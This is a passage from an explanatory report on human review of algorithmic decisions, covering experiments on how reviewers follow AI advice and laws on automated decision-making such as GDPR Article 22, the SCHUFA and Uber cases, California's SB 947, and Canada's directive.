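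In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some got advice from a fair model, some got advice from a generic model, and some got none. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference, because people followed the two kinds of model equally. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the bias against men but did not reduce the bias towards Germans. The generic model turned the bias against men into one against women.

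Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement fits that conclusion, but the generic model still changed who was chosen. A reviewer can reject a machine's advice quite often and still pass on its biases. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission website, said in its summary of the study that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination and might even perpetuate it.

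The experiment paid people for picking good performers, not for being fair, and only a few euros were at stake. The generic lending model was also more accurate on the researchers' data, at about 92% compared with 85%, so participants could earn more by discriminating. But real banks may have the same incentive. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Choosing a better model reduced gender bias more than asking people to correct a bad one did.

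### When people and machines do better together

Some recent results are much more encouraging. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

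When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if no citation seemed to support CORA, but 35% of the time if at least one did. The lower figure comes from only 23 decisions, but the gap is too large to ignore. Trusting a well-supported answer is sensible, since CORA was right far more often when its citations supported it. But the hospital also needs physicians to catch wrong answers that come with a convincing source.

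The physicians did much better with CORA than without it, but CORA alone probably did better than the physicians who used it. On the 192 questions for which three physicians judged the citations, the published figures imply that CORA alone was right about 87% of the time. This pattern is common. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them produced gains where the AI alone was no better than people, and losses where the AI was better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone.

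Hospitals should welcome a tool like CORA if their doctors would otherwise work unaided. But a hospital that could let the AI answer routine questions by itself needs another reason to involve doctors, and that reason may have little to do with accuracy.

People and machines seem to work particularly well together when checking court papers. If someone sued by a creditor doesn't respond, a court can give the creditor a default judgment, so nobody may point out a wrong address or an expired claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant with citations helped people check whether cases met the legal requirements. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time spent on each requirement fell by more than a quarter. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. The study found no evidence that they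 missed more of what they were looking for.

The assistant probably helped because a person could check the address against the cited passage. A medical source takes more interpretation, and a fraud score of 87 doesn't refer to any passage. Daniel's caseworker might do better if the model showed her the two facts behind the score, with links to the documents, instead of the number.

Reviewers' stated trust in a tool is a poor guide to how they use it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study relied little on AI and followed its correct advice more than its incorrect advice. The pilot participants judged short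 primary-care cases, while the dermatologists classified images in their own specialty, so the difference may be due to the task as much as to the people.

### What might make review work

An agency could require reviewers to decide before they see the software's output. Green calls this promising and cites experiments in which it improved the results. But physicians in the CORA study recorded an answer before seeing CORA's, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. The software also saves the agency no work if a caseworker must first investigate every claim from scratch, so the method makes most sense for a small number of grave decisions. It does let the agency compare her first and final answers to see whether the software is improving her judgement.

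An agency can also plant outputs it knows are wrong among the real ones, and stop them before they affect anyone. This would measure the catch rate directly. It might also keep reviewers alert, since people watch a machine more closely when it fails more often, though they might also overturn more right outputs. *EduPanel* used planted errors only to measure its experts, so it doesn't show that planting errors makes anyone better at catching real ones. Good test errors are also hard to make, and Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their original 34. Small tests are unreliable too. If a reviewer catches 15 of 26 planted errors, or 58%, her true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 75%, so the agency still wouldn't know whether she passes the 57% mark.

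Many organisations could more easily count how often reviewers override the system. A rate near zero suggests that they are confirming everything, and Green recommends checking overrides for racial disparities like those among the judges. But the rate alone can be very misleading. The reviewer in the worked example overturns 20 wrong outputs and about 28 right ones. Her total of about 48 overrides for 50 mistakes would look almost perfect in a monthly report, even though she is making the decisions worse. Detecting this requires a second person to decide a sample of her cases from scratch, including some where she agreed with the software. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also recommend auditing agreements and asking reviewers to give reasons for them.

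People who have no time to read the files need lighter caseloads, but extra time doesn't guarantee better review. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors had to review only five conversations a week, yet they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose what to review made the work more interesting, but they still doubted their impact. For similar reasons, Daniel's caseworker might benefit from learning what happened to the claims she cleared.

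*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a redesigned display for checking an AI agent's work, which lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. This could do harm if a manager took their speed and confidence as a reason to give them more cases.

It may help more to send reviewers fewer, well-chosen cases. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 outputs concern claimants with irregular wages, and these contain 30 of the 50 mistakes. If the reviewer sees only those 200 and performs no better than before, she corrects 12 mistakes and adds about 5, so the total falls to about 43. She would also have five times as long for each file. But nobody looks at the other 20 mistakes, and the agency has to know in advance where the software tends to go wrong.

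Green proposes that before a public agency adopts an algorithm for serious decisions, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve. He suggests laboratory tests with ordinary people, then tests with the officials who will do the job, and monitoring once the system is in use. None of the policies he examined required agencies to test people and algorithms together beforehand.

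He doesn't offer a trial showing that this requirement leads to better decisions. The case for it is that the effect of review varies too much for any agency to safely assume it will help. Review led to far fewer errors in court papers, but in pathology it led people to abandon right answers. A small council may reasonably object that it couldn't afford such a study, but 30 councils that buy the same software could share one, preferably run by somebody other than the seller. A harder problem is that people may behave differently at work than in a study, so monitoring after adoption is essential. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

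A useful trial would compare officials alone, the software alone, and the two together. If the software did best alone, the agency would have to justify having an official review the software's decisions. It might have a good reason, such as that the official hears the claimant's side or is accountable for the result, but it should stop telling claimants that the official protects them from the software's mistakes.

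## When the law counts a decision as the machine's own

Human reviewers can change which law applies to a decision even if they catch few mistakes. Several laws protect people when software alone makes a decision about them, so an organisation may be able to avoid these laws by having somebody sign each decision. Whether this works depends on what the law requires of the person who signs.

### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

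In January 1978 France passed a data protection law, a few years after an outcry over a government plan to link its files on citizens. The law barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for their decision. People also gained a right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

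The European Union's data protection directive of 1995 extended the ban on sole reliance to every member state. When the European Commission explained its proposal in 1992, it warned that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. That describes automation bias, which arises only when a person takes part in the decision, yet the directive covered only decisions based solely on automated processing. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018, has the same mismatch.

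### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

Even a system of simple if-then rules can make a decision that the law counts as its own if it evaluates something about the person, according to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. A door that only compares a fingerprint with a stored copy makes no such decision. A European version of Robodebt would probably have counted, because its averaging drew conclusions about people's earnings.

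Refusing a benefit has a legal effect because it settles what the state owes the claimant. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision serious enough to count.

The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions, as Finland's does, must include "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 leaves legislators to choose them. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

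These rights are of little use to people who don't know they have them. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

If Daniel's caseworker confirms his suspension without opening the file, the decision may still count as solely automated under Article 22, although a literal reading would exclude it because a person took part. European regulators rejected that literal reading in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The guidelines treat a decision as solely automated if somebody routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

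This would cover Daniel's case if he could prove how the caseworker reached her decision, but the agency's records may show only that she pressed "Confirm". The case is harder if she reads the file but lets the score sway her. She then passes the regulators' test, so Daniel loses the protection of Article 22, even though the Commission worried about this kind of mistake in 1992.

### When a credit score is the decision

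SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others have. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she considered wrong.

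According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores in general. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. If that was right, OQ couldn't get a full explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA didn't have to explain the lender's decision and the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

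The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as observing that too low a score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court also saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 if only the bank's final step counted as a decision.

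The ruling is a strong answer to human approval that is only a formality. A bank employee may sign every refusal, but the score has already determined the outcome, and SCHUFA produced it without human involvement. The ruling also puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score is calculated.

But the same score may count as a decision at one bank and not at another. One bank might refuse everybody below a fixed score, while a second reads the score alongside payslips and often lends to people the first would refuse. SCHUFA can't tell from its own calculations which bank draws strongly on its score. The refusal rate isn't conclusive either. If a bank refuses 98% of low-scoring applicants, its staff may be following the score blindly, or they may have checked carefully and found that nearly all of them couldn't afford the loan. To tell which, a regulator would have to look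 at how the bank treated applicants with low scores and good payslips.

Under the court's ruling, national law can still authorise credit scores if it includes suitable safeguards, though the German court that referred the case seriously doubted that Germany's existing provision was compatible with Article 22. Regulators and courts have since gone further. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. Two months later, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations.

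### How much an explanation has to reveal

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. Its preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision, but Article 22 does not, and lawyers argued for years about whether such a right existed.

The CJEU largely settled the argument in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she was not creditworthy enough according to the agency's automated assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she might not understand it. The agency might instead show her how far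 different data would have changed the result.

For example, it could tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. If she has actually lived there for five years, she knows which record to correct. She still doesn't know whether frequent movers really repay less often, or whether it is fair to judge her by that. This kind of explanation is much better for finding factual mistakes than for challenging the rule.

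An agency can still claim that some of the information is a trade secret, but it then has to show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides by weighing the agency's interests against the customer's.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If a bank official really weighs the score against other evidence, the customer may have no right to learn how the agency calculated it. An organisation that adds a reviewer may therefore avoid both the ban and the duty to explain. The AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if the decision isn't solely automated.

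### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 came in a case where, according to the regulator, no human signed off on the decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software checked for signs of fraud by drivers, such as taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. When it flagged a driver for possible fraud, it automatically suspended the account. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the regulator, permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers couldn't earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

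The case began in France. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

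In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber a further €824,990,000. It concluded that the deactivations were solely automated because of what the CNIL describes as "the complete absence of human intervention". It also found that the deactivations significantly affected drivers by cutting off their income, and that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

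Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that its policies included human reviews and gave drivers a chance to dispute suspensions, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing as an example the 126 it had deactivated across Europe for low ratings in 2021.

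The appeal may settle the factual dispute about permanent deactivations. The human reviews are a weaker defence. If someone looks at a driver's case only after the software has suspended him, the suspension was still automated, and the review is one of the safeguards an organisation needs when an exception applies. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. The brevity of the suspensions matters more, since a driver locked out for ten minutes loses much less than one locked out for a week. But a week without fares can be a serious loss to someone who lives on them.

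The small number of drivers is relevant to the size of the fine, but not to whether Uber broke the law. The figure of 126 drivers covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and excludes the fraud suspensions. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion. The maximum fine is 4% of turnover, or €1.78 billion, and Uber's was a little under half that. A court could accept that the breach was serious and still find the fine too high.

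The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, who have waited six years since the complaint. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation, according to Sterling. The fine itself remains uncertain until the courts decide the appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

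If a company in Uber's position paid somebody to approve each deactivation in order to avoid another fine, an earlier case suggests that the approval would need to be more than a formality. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber's evidence of human involvement did not persuade the court, which thought the involvement might be little more than symbolic. In a 2025 consultation, the Dutch authority likewise proposed that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use that power when warranted.

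Another case could extend Article 22 well beyond dismissals. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber also breaks the article when its software assigns rides and sets drivers' pay for each one. One badly paid ride hardly affects a driver significantly, but a year of them may affect the driver more than a brief suspension would. If the court looks at each ride separately, the claim may fail even if the software largely determines what drivers earn. If the claim succeeds, Uber would probably have to rely on one of the exceptions and give drivers a way to contest the results, because nobody could review every ride beforehand.

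### A proposal to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. One part has already postponed duties under the AI Act. The changes to the GDPR are in a separate proposal, which had not become law when PPC Land reported on the Uber fine in August 2026.

The proposal would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. At present, a regulator can argue that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if an employee could make it instead. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could make the decision would no longer rule out automating it.

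PPC Land suggests that Uber's case would have looked different under that text. That may be right, because Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automatic suspensions to run its service. It would still have had to show that the suspensions had some connection to the contract, and to tell drivers about them. The proposal would also give companies less reason to add human approval just for show, since they could more often admit that software decides.

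### Britain, California and Australia

Other governments have chosen different starting points.

| Rule | Applies from | Decisions covered | What the affected person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | February 2026 | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| Australia's privacy principle 1.7 | December 10, 2026 | Significant decisions that a program makes or substantially contributes to | A general description in the organisation's privacy policy |
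| California's privacy regulations | January 1, 2027 | Significant decisions in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice beforehand, an opt-out or a human appeal, and an explanation |
| California's SB 947 | July 1, 2027 | Discipline and dismissal decisions that rely solely or primarily on a system | A ban on sole reliance, human corroboration, and notice afterwards |

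To see how these rules treat nominal human approval, suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a worker called Rosa because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes. Her manager approves the recommendation in ten seconds. He doesn't know that she spent those 40 minutes helping an injured colleague, and the software has no record of it.

Amazon may already have let a machine dismiss workers on its own. In a 2018 letter about a dismissed worker in Baltimore, a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations automatically, "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that an automatic system dismissed employees and said that supervisors could override it. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post about SB 947, compares that defence with what California now requires. It uses the researcher Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for processes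 in which people only rubber-stamp a computer's decisions.

#### The British rule and an older duty

Britain has written the test for nominal signatures into statute. Under Article 22A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), as amended, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The involvement of Rosa's manager would probably not count as meaningful, so her employer would have to tell her about the decision and let her challenge it before a person.

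But her employer could openly let the software dismiss her. Britain has largely replaced the European ban with a rule that allows such decisions if there are safeguards. The main exception is decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, which software can make alone only under stricter conditions. (Employment law still protects her against unfair dismissal.) A British employer therefore has less to gain from a nominal signature than a European one, because the signature only lets it avoid the safeguards.

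The weak point is that ministers can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A careful list could make the law clearer to employers and workers, but ten seconds of the manager's time could count as meaningful involvement if the list is lax.

British public officials also have an older duty, separate from data law, to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock applied this test to a minister in a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. An official who stops someone's benefit because of a score, without looking at an explanation already in the file, may break this duty even if she sincerely agrees with the score.

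This duty deals better than Article 22A with the reviewer who looks careful but isn't curious, because it concerns what the official tried to find out. But it has serious limits. Courts generally let the official decide how much to investigate, and step in only if the inquiry was unreasonable. Claimants normally have three months to bring a case. The duty also binds public bodies, not ordinary private employers, so it wouldn't help Rosa.

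#### California's "solely" and "primarily"

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, described the act as the first such law in the United States.

The text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive a notice that names a human contact, and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

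This is better than a rule that covers only sole reliance, because adding a signature doesn't remove every duty. Rosa's manager must check something before he can lawfully approve her dismissal. But the law allows him to corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. He could open the scanner log, see 40 idle minutes and confirm that the software counted correctly. The output would then be accurate and corroborated, and Rosa would lose her job without anyone asking what she had been doing during those minutes.

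The bill was stronger earlier in the year. The June version analysed in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) required the reviewer to investigate independently, which would at least have given the manager a reason to talk to Rosa. In April the duties had applied whenever an employer used a system's output "to assist" a decision, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026). Employers could fairly object that this test was too broad because it might cover a manager who glanced at an attendance score before dismissing somebody for theft. But the law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer may claim that the software was only one of several factors.

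The law partly answers that claim by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Once it's established in a case that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. But somebody has to bring the case first, and Rosa may never learn she had anything to complain about, because an employer who denies relying on the software won't send a notice. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025, partly over the breadth of its notification requirements.

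Rosa can't sue under the new law either. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to do so. They left enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A warehouse that unlawfully dismissed 300 people would pay $150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, though a court could also award punitive damages. A large employer might find the penalties cheaper than hiring enough managers to investigate.

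Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation" from the main duties. Drivers like those in the Uber case may therefore fall outside the law if they count as independent contractors, although they could argue that its broad definition of employment covers them.

California's privacy regulations may fill part of that gap, since they also cover opportunities for independent contractors. They set a stricter test of human involvement than SB 947. The person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. If Rosa's explanation counts as relevant information, her manager would fail this test even if he checked the scanner log. Her employer would then have to give her notice before using the system, an explanation, and either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. The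 regulations apply only to businesses covered by California's consumer privacy law, so they don't bind public agencies.

#### Australia's disclosure duty

Australia's new duty is the hardest of these to avoid by having a person sign off on the decision. According to *The ADM moment* (Min, 2026), it covers programs that "substantially contribute to" a significant decision as well as those that make one. If the duty applied to Rosa's employer, the company would therefore have to disclose the software whether her manager spent ten seconds or an hour on the case.

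However, the employer would only have to describe in a privacy policy how programs use personal information. It wouldn't have to tell Rosa that a program contributed to her dismissal, give her reasons or let anyone reconsider the decision. The policy might help a journalist or a union discover that the employer uses such software, which people who received Robodebt letters couldn't easily find out. Legislators may also find it easier to cover every assisted decision when organisations have to do so little to comply.

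### Whether these rights survive better machines

Min argues that privacy law provides a firmer basis than the AI Act for requiring human involvement, because privacy law's rules on automated decisions rest on self-determination, which more accurate machines don't affect.

This argument is persuasive about California's opt-out, since a person can use it to refuse even a perfectly accurate system. It is less persuasive about Article 22, which lets a legislature authorise an automated decision that the affected person never agreed to. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should also minimise errors and prevent discrimination. If software did both better than people, part of the reason for the ban would disappear. Even California lets a business offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out.

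The right to contest a decision has a more lasting basis, because the person affected may know something that isn't in the system's data. The software counted Rosa's 40 idle minutes correctly, so making it more accurate wouldn't help her. She needs to reach someone who will ask why the scanner was idle and can give her the job back, and she needs this just as much if her manager read the whole log before approving her dismissal.

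## Tests for which decisions to keep with people

A right to contest a decision helps people only after the decision has gone against them. A legislature may also want to bar machines from making some decisions at all, and then needs a test for which ones. European data law's threshold of significant effects is too coarse for this, because it covers a refused phone contract as well as a dismissal from a job. *Germany*, a study of automated administration (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer 2026), quotes a broader principle from Bremen's 1947 state constitution: "Man outranks technology and machines". But this principle is too general to settle particular cases, such as whether a parking fine needs a human signature.

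Legislators and campaigners have come up with at least five more definite tests.

### Proof before use

In 2019 Noel Sharkey, who had proposed the scale of human control over weapons, called for a moratorium on "all algorithms that impact on people's lives", according to FEED Magazine's *Fighting AI bias*. He worried about bias in software for hiring, welfare, bail and prison decisions. Computing's *AI expert calls for end to use of 'racially biased' algorithms* reports that he wanted companies to test such software as drug makers test new medicines. The companies would test it on at least hundreds of thousands of people, preferably millions, until it showed no major built-in bias.

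A model can work well for most people and still fail a small group, so the numbers are not as excessive as they sound. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Algorithmic Injustice*, a comment piece that also calls for drug-style testing, describes a program trained on people's drawings of shoes. Most people had drawn plain shoes or trainers, so the program failed to recognise high heels as shoes.

Suppose a welfare model wrongly refuses 8% of most claimants but 9% of a minority who make up one claimant in 50. The number of minority claimants a tester needs is roughly

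n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/k] / (p − q)²

where p is the minority's rate of wrongful refusal, q is everyone else's, and k is the number of other claimants for each minority claimant, here 49. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The answer is about 6,500 minority claimants, or 330,000 claimants in all. A council that handles 4,000 claims a year would need more than 80 years to collect them, and somebody would have to establish the right answer in every case.

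The best objection came from the police in Durham, England, who were piloting a model that predicted reoffending from 34 facts about a suspect, to help officers decide who was eligible for deferred prosecution. According to UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making*, the force warned against demanding "some hypothetical perfection" and suggested considering what would happen without such models. A moratorium returns the decisions to officers, who have never passed a trial either.

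Sharkey's analogy suggests that researchers could compare the software with the officials it would replace, as they often compare a new drug with the existing treatment. That would be a fairer test than requiring the software to be free of major bias. A harder problem is that a drug stays the same after approval, while a developer may change a model every few months. Under its own rules, Canada's government treats a system as new if someone upgrades its analytical capabilities, but not if they only carry out routine maintenance.

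This test doesn't permanently reserve any decision for people. A machine that passed it could in principle make any decision, so the limits on machines loosen as they improve.

### Discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if legislation permits this and there is neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation" (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An official has discretion if the law lets her choose what to do, for instance whether to close a noisy bar. She has a margin of appreciation if courts largely accept her judgement of whether a vague condition is met, as they do with many exam grades.

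Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found only a few uses so far, namely broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration. The broadcasting rule, in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the ban on automating discretionary decisions. The latest reform of the Act, as a committee recommended it in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), concentrates on electronic communication and does not change section 35a.

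The test is attractive because a lawyer can usually apply it by reading the statute. It resembles Amanda Sharkey's criterion of ambiguity, but the two can lead to different results. If a law requires an official to refuse a permit when there is a "prevailing public interest" against it, a court can fully review the official's answer, so the official has no discretion in the legal sense. Yet programmers can't turn that phrase into a simple rule. Conversely, a law may give an official discretion, but the facts of a particular case may leave only one lawful option. Some scholars think that software may then decide.

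Other German laws are looser. Software may assess taxes unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A warning from the tax office's risk software, a random check or the taxpayer's own request on the tax return sends the case to an official. Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions. It requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings that aren't digital.

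The main weakness of section 35a is that legislators can satisfy it by making the law cruder. If a statute lets officials reduce a benefit "where appropriate", they must consider the claimant's circumstances. If legislators replace those words with a fixed cut of 30%, software can make the decision, though the effect on a family may be worse than before. The section also does not restrict software that only helps officials decide. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials with such software may stop using the discretion the law gives them.

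More capable software weakens part of the case for this test. German authorities mainly use software that follows fixed steps, whereas a language model can apply a vague phrase to a case file and give reasons. But a legislature may grant discretion because it wants an official to make the choice and answer for it, and that reason would remain however capable the software became.

### Severity

Canada's federal government sorts automated systems into four levels by how much harm they could do. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that determines the system's level. The government amended the underlying directive on June 24, 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table shows the main requirements in the draft of those amendments, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

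| Level | Likely effects | Who decides | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | The system may decide alone | A published general explanation |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | The system may decide alone | Review by at least one expert, and an individual explanation of any refusal |
| III | High, hard to reverse, possibly ongoing | A person makes the final decision | As for Level II, plus recurring staff training and approval by the head of the department |
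| IV | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A person makes the final decision | As for Level III, but with at least two experts and approval by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Before the amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision at the top two levels.

A system's level depends only partly on how severely its decisions could affect people. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives a system up to 169 points, of which 52 are for its impact on people and the environment, 8 for the type of decision, and 55 for questions about data. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision type, and no other points, would score 60, or about 36%. That would put it at Level II, where no person has to make the decision. A real system would score other points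 too, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III.

Good safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system with a risk score of 98 points would drop from 58% to 49%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. Under the instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option, which rewards them for not knowing.

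The directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by adding a signature. But according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers only about 97 federal institutions, and the Canada Revenue Agency isn't one of them. It also excludes software that only applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, no matter how serious the consequences. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada sees gaps in the oversight of advanced AI and calls for mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

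A more basic objection is that high stakes don't by themselves favour a human decision. If a mistake could kill someone, it matters even more who makes fewer mistakes, and that may be the machine. High stakes are a strong reason for more testing and better explanations, but they justify a human decision only if the person improves the result or adds something else that matters, such as being accountable for it.

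### Direction

Some American states let software approve medical care but not refuse it. A California law that took effect in January 2025 forbids health insurers' software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can make that judgement. A 2025 Texas law forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly". An Arizona law, also passed in 2025, requires a medical director to review refusals individually and use independent judgement. Kela follows a similar pattern without such a law, letting its software award student aid that matches the application.

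These rules change an insurer's incentives as well as its procedure. If software can refuse a $40 blood test at no cost, the insurer saves $40. If a doctor has to review the request before the insurer can refuse it, and her time costs $50, the insurer does better to pay for the test.

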